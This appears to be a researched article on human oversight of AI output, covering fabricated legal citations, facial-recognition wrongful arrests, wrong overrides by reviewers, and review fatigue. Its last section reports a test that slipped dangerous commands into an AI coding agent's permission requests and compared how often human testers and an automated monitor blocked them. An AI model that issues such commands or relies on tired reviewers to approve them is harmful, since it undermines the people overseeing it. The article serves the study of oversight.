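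Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easiest to get. This partly explains why 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 12 October, or 68%, were American, according to a count by the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026).

Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They have no colleague to check their work, so the total greatly overstates how often review inside law firms has failed. The number of cases also fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

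### From an AI outline to a $31,100 sanction

*Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, is unusually well documented because the lawyers had to explain under oath what each of them had done. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published their statements with the sanctions order. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to manage a dispute over documents, asked both sides for a short brief on whether he should privately inspect papers that the insurer wanted to withhold.

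A senior partner at Ellis George was preparing for a trial that began on the day of the deadline. He used two AI legal research tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and Google's chatbot Gemini to prepare an outline. On 9 April he emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning that he had used AI. An associate there wrote the brief from the outline, adding cases he had found and checked himself. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft but did not look up the citations. Ellis George then took charge of the final version and filed it at about noon on 14 April.

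About nine of the 27 citations contained errors, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The senior partner could not tell which tool had caused the errors, or whether he had introduced some himself while copying his notes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 paper that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% even in specialised legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering.

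At least three lawyers could have caught the false citations:

| Lawyer | When he could have checked | What he assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Before sending the outline, and again before filing | The people drafting the brief would check its citations |
| Associate, K&L Gates | While writing the draft | Someone had already checked the outline's citations |
| Partner, K&L Gates | While commenting on the draft | Finalising and filing would include a citation check |

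Each assumption was understandable. The associate had worked at Ellis George and knew its standards, and the K&L Gates partner had worked with the senior partner for years. But all three left the outline's citations to somebody else. If each had looked up every citation and independently missed 10% of the false ones, only one false citation in a thousand would have got through.

Wilner found the first problems in an afternoon. He received the brief at about noon and went to Westlaw, a legal database, to read some of the decisions it cited. At 4:06 p.m. he emailed the lawyers that he could not find one of the cases, or a long quotation supposedly from another. He had searched for the missing case by its citation and then by the parties' names, which should take a minute or two. Checking a quotation takes longer because someone has to open the decision and find the passage. Nobody recorded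 how long a proper check would have taken, but at five minutes per citation, which is only a guess, all 27 would have taken about two and a quarter hours.

Reading the brief carefully would probably not have exposed the errors. The lawyers argued afterwards that its statements of law were all correct, and Wilner agreed that the invented material was not far off, so even an expert could have missed it. Checking only that each case existed would have missed most of the problems. Of the ten faulty citations that all three lawyers later listed, two were to cases that appeared not to exist, and eight were to real decisions but had faulty quotations or wrong page numbers.

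### A second chance to find the errors

Within about two hours of Wilner's email, the lawyers filed a revised brief that replaced the two items he had named but still contained about six AI errors. The K&L Gates partner later explained that he had been confident the problem was limited to those two items. Wilner had reported only what he happened to look up, but the lawyers treated his list as complete. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment made a similar mistake when they took an unmarked image as reassurance.

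One of the replacements was also strange, because it was an Arizona Supreme Court decision cited to support a sentence about the attitude of California courts.

The covering email described the two false citations as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. The K&L Gates lawyers did not yet know that their colleague had used AI. The next day, Wilner demanded sworn explanations. All three lawyers then checked every citation in the brief within three days.

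On 5 May Wilner struck out the plaintiff's briefs and refused the access to documents requested in them. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, including $26,100 for his own fees for dealing with the matter. He called the episode a "collective debacle" but did not penalise any lawyer individually. He wrote that the brief had at first persuaded or at least intrigued him, and that he had come close to including the false material in a judicial order.

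### When the reviewer adds the error

Errors can also enter a document during review. The *Sanctions Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama describes five false citations in two motions that Butler Snow lawyers filed in a prisoner's lawsuit. A junior lawyer drafted both motions and sent them to a supervising partner, who added citations from ChatGPT without verifying them. The junior lawyer corrected grammar and typing errors in the additions, but he did not usually check citations from his supervisors.

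A second partner scanned one of the motions on a Sunday night and approved it within about fifteen minutes. He said he had not looked closely because his fellow partner had already reviewed it. That earlier review had introduced the false citation.

The second partner had some reason for his trust. In more than a decade of working together, he had never known his colleague to add a citation without validating it. After the incident, 28 lawyers from another firm checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the group's federal court filings and found no other fabricated ones. A colleague who had looked up all of those citations might well have stopped checking after finding no fabrications. But that record came from traditional research, so it was no guide to whether a chatbot's citations were real.

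Butler Snow had required written permission and full accuracy checks for this kind of AI use since June 2023. The partner knew the policy and ignored it. The prisoner's lawyers found the false citations eight days after the first motion was filed.

Courts have divided the blame differently. In Alabama the judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She spared their firm, which she said had "acted reasonably" to prevent such misconduct, according to ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow*. In California only the firms paid. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but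 he took responsibility for its errors.

### Arrests after a false face match

In a typical police facial recognition search, a detective submits an image of the culprit, often from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. If the database has no photograph of the culprit, the best match is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

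In Florence, Kentucky, a face recognition match led police to arrest and jail Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, after he showed that he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) covers his lawsuit against the detective, who Osorio alleges relied on the match alone and did not properly verify his identity. He also alleges that department policy allowed officers to use facial recognition only for leads, not to establish a suspect's identity.

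If those allegations are true, the detective's review failed as a safeguard. Police already had a date and a place for the crime, and they could have tried to find out where Osorio was at the time before arresting him. Instead, he had to provide evidence of his whereabouts himself after he was jailed.

In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective did not have automatic protection from liability at this stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the court has yet to establish what the detective did.

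Police also relied on a witness in an earlier case in Detroit. A search using a still from a shop's security video returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police put his picture in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him for a crime he had not committed.

### Why the witness was not an independent check

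The contractor and the software had both compared Williams with the same video, so her choice was not the separate piece of evidence it appeared to be. If Williams resembled the thief closely enough to come up in the search, he was also likely to stand out in the line-up.

A witness who saw the crime can rely on their own memory, but a similar problem remains. Suppose police think there is a 50% chance that their suspect is guilty, and that a witness would pick a guilty suspect from a line-up 80% of the time. If police found the suspect through other evidence, such as a fingerprint, an innocent suspect would look no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up, so the witness might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked would then raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 89%.

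Now suppose software chose the suspect because he looks like the culprit. The witness might then pick an innocent suspect 60% of the time, and being picked would raise the probability of guilt only to 57%. These percentages are invented, and the real ones would vary with the quality of the image and the witness's memory. But the same confident identification is much weaker evidence of guilt after a face search, and neither the witness nor a jury can tell that from the line-up.

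Larger databases make the problem worse. If one person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a witness, a database of ten million people contains about a hundred such people.

A detective who compares the two photographs faces the same difficulty, because the software returned that face for its likeness. The radiologists who treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading made the same mistake. People vary widely in their ability to tell faces apart, CU Boulder Today reports, but choosing a better reviewer would help only up to a point.

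Independent evidence has to come from something other than the suspect's face. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* reports that US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting. Software had matched her face to a bank theft under investigation in Fargo, North Dakota. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, reports that independent records cleared her and that she spent four months in jail, rather than the six in TechSpot's headline. Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. Fargo police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

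When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would not arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that directly followed one. This goes further than the policy described in the Kentucky complaint. A detective told only that a match is a lead may believe that a witness's identification has confirmed it. Detroit's rule prevents an arrest on that basis by requiring evidence from another source.

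### Why the two checks need different safeguards

Anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation against it in minutes, without knowing who wrote the brief, and a failed search is strong evidence of an error. A law firm's main task is to make sure that a particular person does the check. A fourth reader of the Lacey brief would not have helped if that reader had also assumed that someone else was checking.

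A detective has no equivalent list of correct answers, so corroborating a match means gathering new information, such as bank records or a phone's location. This can take days and may require a court order. The new information may also be inconclusive, because many innocent people cannot prove where they were on a particular afternoon. Asking more people to look at the photographs is quicker but adds little evidence.

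In court, people outside the firm also have a reason to look for errors. Wilner found the first false citations within hours, and the prisoner's lawyers in Alabama found the ones in their case within days. But the charges against Osorio lasted until the year after his arrest. A jailed suspect may have to collect the evidence that the investigator skipped, with much less access to records.

Neither record shows how many errors reviewers caught before they did harm. Charlotin's database leaves out false citations that lawyers removed from drafts and those that no court noticed. If each of its 2,334 cases counts as one missed error, reviewers could have caught another 2,334 errors (a catch rate of 50%) or about 231,000 (99%). The recent fall in cases could come from better models, more careful checking or both.

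The record of arrests is even less complete. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count cannot include innocent people who never cleared their names, or whose lawyers never learned that police had used a face search. It also leaves out false matches that detectives investigated and ruled out.

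## When do reviewers override an AI that was right?

Reviewers override correct AI output when they cannot tell that it is better than their own answer, or when they give too much weight to something the AI left out. Participants in the heart-sound experiment did this while the system was still working well, and studies of office professionals, cardiologists, bail judges and hiring managers have found similar errors. These errors are harder to spot than an invented citation because the AI's better answer never takes effect, so often nobody learns how it would have turned out.

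### Better models, same grades

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a task from their own profession. Merali randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. One asked data analysts to compare four designs for an online checkout page, calculate confidence intervals and recommend a design in a memo of 250 to 300 words. Experienced members of the same profession graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it scored 5 or more.

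Merali also had 11 models do some of the tasks with no human involved. These were all analysis and writing tasks, which a chatbot could complete without other software.

| Who did the work | Average grade, weakest models | Average grade, strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| A person using the model | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |
| A person without AI | 3.5 | 3.5 |

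People and the weakest models did better together than either did alone, but people using the strongest models submitted work that was much worse than what those models could produce by themselves.

The models' own grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, while the grades of people using the models stayed near 4.35. The estimated change in people's grades is uncertain because the comparison included only 167 people. Still, its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.33 points per tenfold increase to a rise of 0.27, which rules out a gain as large as the models' own. The averages for individual models are less reliable because Merali collected only about ten unaided answers from each.

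One table in the paper seems to contradict this result. In it, grades on the same kind of task rise by about 0.03 points for each month newer the model is. However, that sample appears to include the people who had no AI, whom Merali counted as month zero, so the rise could come mostly from having a model at all rather than from having a newer one.

### Did people spoil good drafts?

Merali concludes that participants "actively degrade" the strongest models' work, pulling it towards their own standard. The trial doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure how much of the AI's text people changed. Some participants may never have seen a draft that would have scored 6, perhaps because they asked for help with only one paragraph, left out half the instructions or wrote most of the memo themselves. On average, participants rated how much they used the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5.

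Partial use could account for the whole gap with strong models. If a third of participants submitted a strong model's answer unchanged and scored 6, while the other two-thirds ignored the model and scored 3.52, the average would be about 4.35 even though nobody had made a good draft worse. Partial use can't explain the results with weak models. The weak models and unaided people both scored about 3.5, so any mixture of the two would also score about 3.5. Participants scored higher than that, so they must have improved the models' drafts or used them to improve their own.

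Participants had little financial reason to make a good draft worse. Raising its grade from 5 to 7 earned them nothing extra, and lowering it from 6 to 4 halved their pay. Those who lowered a grade this way presumably could not tell how good the draft was. Some may also have reworded text to make it sound less like a chatbot, since Merali paid nothing for the lowest grades and lists evidence of bot use among the usual reasons for them.

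Grading could also contribute. The graders used the same rubric for everyone, but if they liked a strong model's fluent, orderly prose, a participant who rewrote it would lose marks even when the advice was just as sound. Merali's website monitored how participants used the models, so comparing each conversation with the final submission might separate these explanations. For now, the trial is good evidence that people failed to benefit from stronger models, but much weaker evidence that they made those models' work worse.

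The pattern also depends on the task. In an earlier paper with the same title, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in the model's training compute. Translators can check a draft against the original sentence by sentence, which may make a good draft easier to recognise.

Revising an AI draft can also improve it. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared three versions of explanations about end-of-life care. Health professionals gave a score of 4 or more to an estimated 85% of the AI drafts revised by a physician, 65% of the explanations written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by the AI alone. In this study, the AI's drafts were no better than the physicians' own explanations, so the physicians had more to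 add.

### Correct diagnoses that cardiologists rejected

A medical experiment shows wrong overrides more clearly, because the software's answer was on the screen and experts had settled the diagnosis. It concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Cardiologists usually judge its severity from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The classic sign of severe disease is a large pressure difference across the valve, but some patients have a dangerously narrow valve and only a small pressure difference, often because little blood is flowing through it. This "low-gradient" form is easy to mistake for moderate disease.

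In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) had five cardiologists at an Arkansas hospital read 200 echocardiograms, half of which showed severe stenosis. Each cardiologist read every scan twice, once with the software's result and once without, in sessions at least four weeks apart. The software, which uses the scan's measurements but not its images, flagged all 100 severe cases.

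The reported percentages imply these totals for the five cardiologists together:

| Type of severe stenosis | Readings in each condition | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-gradient | 235 | 14 (6.0%) | 6 (2.6%) |
| Low-gradient | 265 | 89 (33.6%) | 75 (28.3%) |
| Total | 500 | 103 (20.6%) | 81 (16.2%) |

The software flagged every severe case, so all 81 misses in the last column were cases where the cardiologists overrode a correct flag. They rejected more than a quarter of the correct flags on low-gradient cases, where they most needed help. The overall improvement, from 103 misses to 81, was not statistically significant.

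The cardiologists had some reason to be sceptical. The software also flagged 18 of the 50 patients with moderate stenosis, so 15% of its flags in this test were wrong by the experts' standard. In an ordinary clinic, where far fewer than half of patients have severe stenosis, a larger share of its flags would probably be wrong. In an earlier American validation study, the software found only 82% of severe cases, so its perfect score here is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

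Some of the overrides may also have been reasonable disagreements. The experts made their diagnoses from the scans alone, and doctors sometimes need another test to tell severe low-gradient disease from a milder condition that looks like it. A cardiologist who reports moderate stenosis but orders the right test does less harm than one who sends the patient home. Playford and colleagues asked the cardiologists separately whether each patient should have further investigation, and those decisions did become significantly more accurate with the software.

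Playford and colleagues suggest that long-standing habits made the cardiologists resist the software. The evidence for this is thin and rests largely on one cardiologist, whose accuracy was low without the software and did not improve with it. When the researchers left that cardiologist out, the improvement in accuracy became significant, but dropping a poor performer after seeing the results tends to have that effect. The software's maker, Echo IQ, sponsored the study, employs one of the paper's authors and paid consulting fees to two others. These ties are a reason for caution about blaming the doctors, but they matter less for the main result, because it was disappointing for the company.

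### What happens across many experiments

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the two together beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

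Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) quotes a starker conclusion from the same review, that physician-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone. Both findings can be true, because a doctor can improve by using AI and still do worse than the AI would have done alone. In an experiment described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's recommendations than without them, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

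In an essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by the Medical Economics article, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and others argue that having physicians correct AI is likely to make its performance worse. They cite the 52-study review and *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which analysed 106 experiments from many fields. It found that combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but that adding a person lowered them when the AI was better.

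This is roughly what the accuracy formula predicts, but an average over many experiments may not hold in a particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have tested modern language models. Most of the evidence in the JAMA essay comes from simulated examinations, and two of its four authors run or invest in medical AI companies. Small experiments can be consistent with either view. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians using AI did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but the result was compatible with the physicians being considerably better or worse.

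The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked design features that help people learn. Reviewers can't learn to make fewer wrong overrides if they never find out which ones were wrong. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but many workplaces also don't tell reviewers which of their overrides were mistakes.

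### Why nobody can simply count a judge's mistakes

Bail judges in many American courts see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant until trial. If a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, the court later learns whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again. But when a judge detains someone the algorithm recommended releasing, the court can't learn whether that person would have done either if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for the people judges release.

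Suppose 100 defendants have low risk scores and judges release 80 of them, of whom 12 go on to miss court or be arrested. If the judges had released all 100, the total could have been anything from 12 to 32. The other 20 would not necessarily have behaved like the 80. The judges may have detained them because of something worrying that the score left out, in which case they were riskier, or because of prejudice, in which case they may not have been riskier.

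Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which studies 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and 62 judges made the decisions. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

The method relies on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges. For arrests at the same time and place, the assignment was close to random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 14% of those released do. Extending that line to a judge who releases everybody gives 16%, an estimate of the risk of the whole group, including the people whom real judges detained. Angelova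 and colleagues did this with data from all the judges and repeated it at different score cut-offs to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced by itself at any given release rate.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge may override the algorithm only to be more cautious or more lenient overall, which is a choice about how much risk to accept. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend detention too often. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of the first randomised trial of a widely used pretrial score, found that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. A judge who corrected only for that harshness would look no worse than the algorithm when the two were compared at the same release rate.

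On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. With about 31,000 releases in the sample, that is roughly 750 extra defendants who missed court or were arrested. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

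These results depend on extrapolating a line beyond most of the data, although other ways of extrapolating gave similar answers. Without extrapolation, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all badly. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, so a court could not use them to decide which judges to trust with overrides.

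The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Both facts weaken the defense that judges made some of the apparent errors because they were pursuing other goals. The same method would be much harder to apply to sentencing, where judges may also weigh punishment or a defendant's youth. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a Virginia risk tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. They often didn't, and whether that was a mistake depends on what the sentences were meant to achieve.

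### Overrides that depend on race or on who takes the blame

Kentucky introduced a pretrial risk tool partly to get more people released before trial. According to *Ghosting the Machine*, releases did not increase overall, and racial disparities grew, because judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Legal scholar Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which Angelova and colleagues cite, also found that judges often departed from the tool's recommendations. The racial gap suggests that many of these overrides were wrong but doesn't prove it, since nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released.

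Judges may also care about how a decision will look if it goes badly. Before June 2011, Kentucky's judges saw risk scores without recommendations (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). After that, they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. The economist Alex Albright used this change to isolate the effect of the recommendations. In cases near the cut-off, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

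The recommendation gave judges little information about the defendant beyond the score. Albright's explanation is that it made mistakes less damaging for them, because a judge who released someone on the algorithm's advice could share the blame if that person committed a crime. If so, some judges had been setting harsh bail to protect themselves even when they accepted the algorithm's risk estimate, and better evidence of its accuracy would not have changed those decisions.

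### Hiring against the test

Hiring has its own selective-labels problem, because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that had begun testing applicants for jobs similar to data entry and call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant's answers green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better rating.

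The main measure of a hire's quality was how long the worker stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Among workers who had left, those with green scores stayed 12 days longer than those with yellow scores, who stayed 18 days longer than those with red.

Hoffman and colleagues compared managers because comparing only the people hired would be misleading. A manager who picks a yellow applicant may have noticed something impressive in the interview, so the yellow applicants who get jobs are probably better than those who don't. If managers make exceptions because they know something useful, those who make more exceptions should end up with better workers. Instead, with similar pools of applicants, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the companies that recorded output per hour, the exceptions didn't bring in more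 productive workers.

This comparison has a weakness that the bail study avoids. The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would appear to have passed them over. The green applicants might also have been unusually weak in some of the pools where managers made exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues tested for these problems and still found that exceptions were associated with worse hires. This result is an average, so some exceptions could still have been good decisions.

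### When the reviewer knows something useful

Economists call information private when the reviewer has it and the algorithm does not use it, even if it is printed in the file. In the bail study, private information included details of the charges, homelessness and signs of mental illness, which appeared in the judge's report but did not affect the score.

Such a fact justifies an override only if it is informative enough to change the decision. Suppose an algorithm puts a defendant's risk of misconduct at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the court detains people only above 50%. The judge then learns something that is three times as common among defendants who commit misconduct as among those who don't. That raises the odds to 3 to 4, or a risk of 43%, so the defendant should still go free. To justify detention, the fact would have to be more than four times as common among those who commit misconduct.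 If it were only 1.2 times as common, the risk would rise to just 23%.

These figures are invented, but they show how a judge can notice something real and still be wrong to override. The calculation also assumes that the score does not already include the fact. A judge who adjusts a score because of a long criminal record counts that record twice if the score already includes previous convictions.

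Angelova and colleagues found signs that the less accurate judges misjudged the evidence in this way. These judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to the aggravating factors in the report, which predicted more. They also began detaining more low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, shows that their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points, while the more accurate judges showed no such drop.

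The researchers tested whether private information was responsible by training a second algorithm to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the information available to the first. The more accurate judges had lower misconduct rates than this imitation, so whatever they added to that information improved their decisions. The less accurate judges did worse than the algorithm's imitation of them. In a survey about setting bail, the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

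*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who answered a child-maltreatment hotline and decided which reports needed a closer look. An algorithm gave each report a risk score, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. General distrust of the algorithm would have led them to reject right and wrong scores equally often, so they must have been able to tell some of them apart.

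They could do this because they had another source of information. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the fault affected the inputs about a family's previous contact with child services, and that the workers could look up the correct records themselves. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording. The researchers also avoided the selective-labels problem, because they could identify a wrong score from the faulty inputs without knowing what later happened to the child. They therefore measured how well staff noticed a malfunction, but a correctly calculated score can also misjudge a family.

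### Why a low override rate proves little

An organisation may take a low override rate as a sign that its AI is accurate and its reviewers are careful. The same rate can arise in very different ways. In each of these invented examples, reviewers change 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2%:

| What happens | Wrong overrides | Missed errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is 98% accurate and reviewers change only its errors | 0 | 0 | 100% |
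| The AI is 98% accurate and reviewers change outputs at random | 196 | 196 | 96.1% |
| The AI is 80% accurate and reviewers correct a tenth of its errors | 0 | 1,800 | 82% |

To tell these apart, the organisation has to find the right answer for a sample of cases, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the AI.

Override rates from real cases are no more informative. In the bail study, the more and less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Ranking the judges by override rate would not have shown which of them were improving the court's decisions.

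Reviewers can also start agreeing with an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon after the election, they went back to overriding these recommendations as usual, and misconduct rates had hardly changed.

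## How does workload turn review into routine approval?

Suppose an AI system produces 400 outputs a day and a proper check of each takes four minutes. Checking them all would take about 26.7 hours. Two reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on the job have 12 hours in total, or 1.8 minutes per output. Checking every output properly would take five reviewers.

If the two reviewers spend four minutes on each output, they finish 180 a day and leave 220. The organisation can make the rest wait, but after a five-day week the queue holds 1,100 outputs, about six days' work. Otherwise, it can let them take effect unchecked, or the reviewers can hurry. Hurried checks are harder to notice than a queue, which keeps somebody waiting for an answer, because the log still shows a person's approval beside every output.

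Rushing through every output can catch more errors than checking a random sample carefully. In the same total time, a reviewer could spend four minutes on each of 180 outputs or 1.8 minutes on each of 400. If a four-minute check catches 40% of errors, checking 180 of the 400 at random catches 18% of all the errors. Rushing through all 400 does better if a 1.8-minute check still catches more than 18%. That is plausible when errors are obvious at a glance, but unlikely when the reviewer has to open a second document, as a lawyer does to check a quotation, because half a search may find nothing.

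### A software company whose output doubled

All three results appeared at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. It is uncertain how much of this rise AI caused. Comparisons of each developer before and after adopting the tools suggest a gain of about 1.5 times, and the rest of the rise occurred across all developers at the same time.

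The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer's workload more than doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
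| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Changes took longer to get from first draft to merge, so there was a queue. By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human review. Where people still reviewed changes, the median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had kept to their old standard, they would probably have commented on more than three changes a month. However, a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, and He and colleagues didn't measure how long reviewers spent.

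Yet the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Human comments may also have been mostly about style and design, which seldom lead anyone to undo a change.

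This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the lost reviews were useless. He et al. note that reverts miss many defects and say little about whether the code will be hard to maintain. Reverts per developer also rose to an estimated 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. Customers are affected by the total number of faults, regardless of the share of changes that cause them.

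Public code shows a less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author reviewed changes to open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. About 80% of changes without signs of AI use were reviewed this way, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a small number of prolific people produced it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of them already worked with little review.

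### Rare errors and repeated prompts

More time helps only if reviewers spend it looking. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People learn to give up sooner when they rarely find anything. Crosman (2026), in *Another potential AI problem*, reports that bank leaders have begun to worry about this effect in staff who check AI models that are usually right.

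Attention also declines over time, as Bainbridge pointed out about operators watching a quiet control panel. Coding agents can expose a reviewer to both problems at once. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic put the share of these requests that users accepted at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

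A 97% approval rate could be right if 97% of the commands are harmless. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of those that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

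Using both checks would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89% with auto mode alone to 89.6%, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode had allowed.

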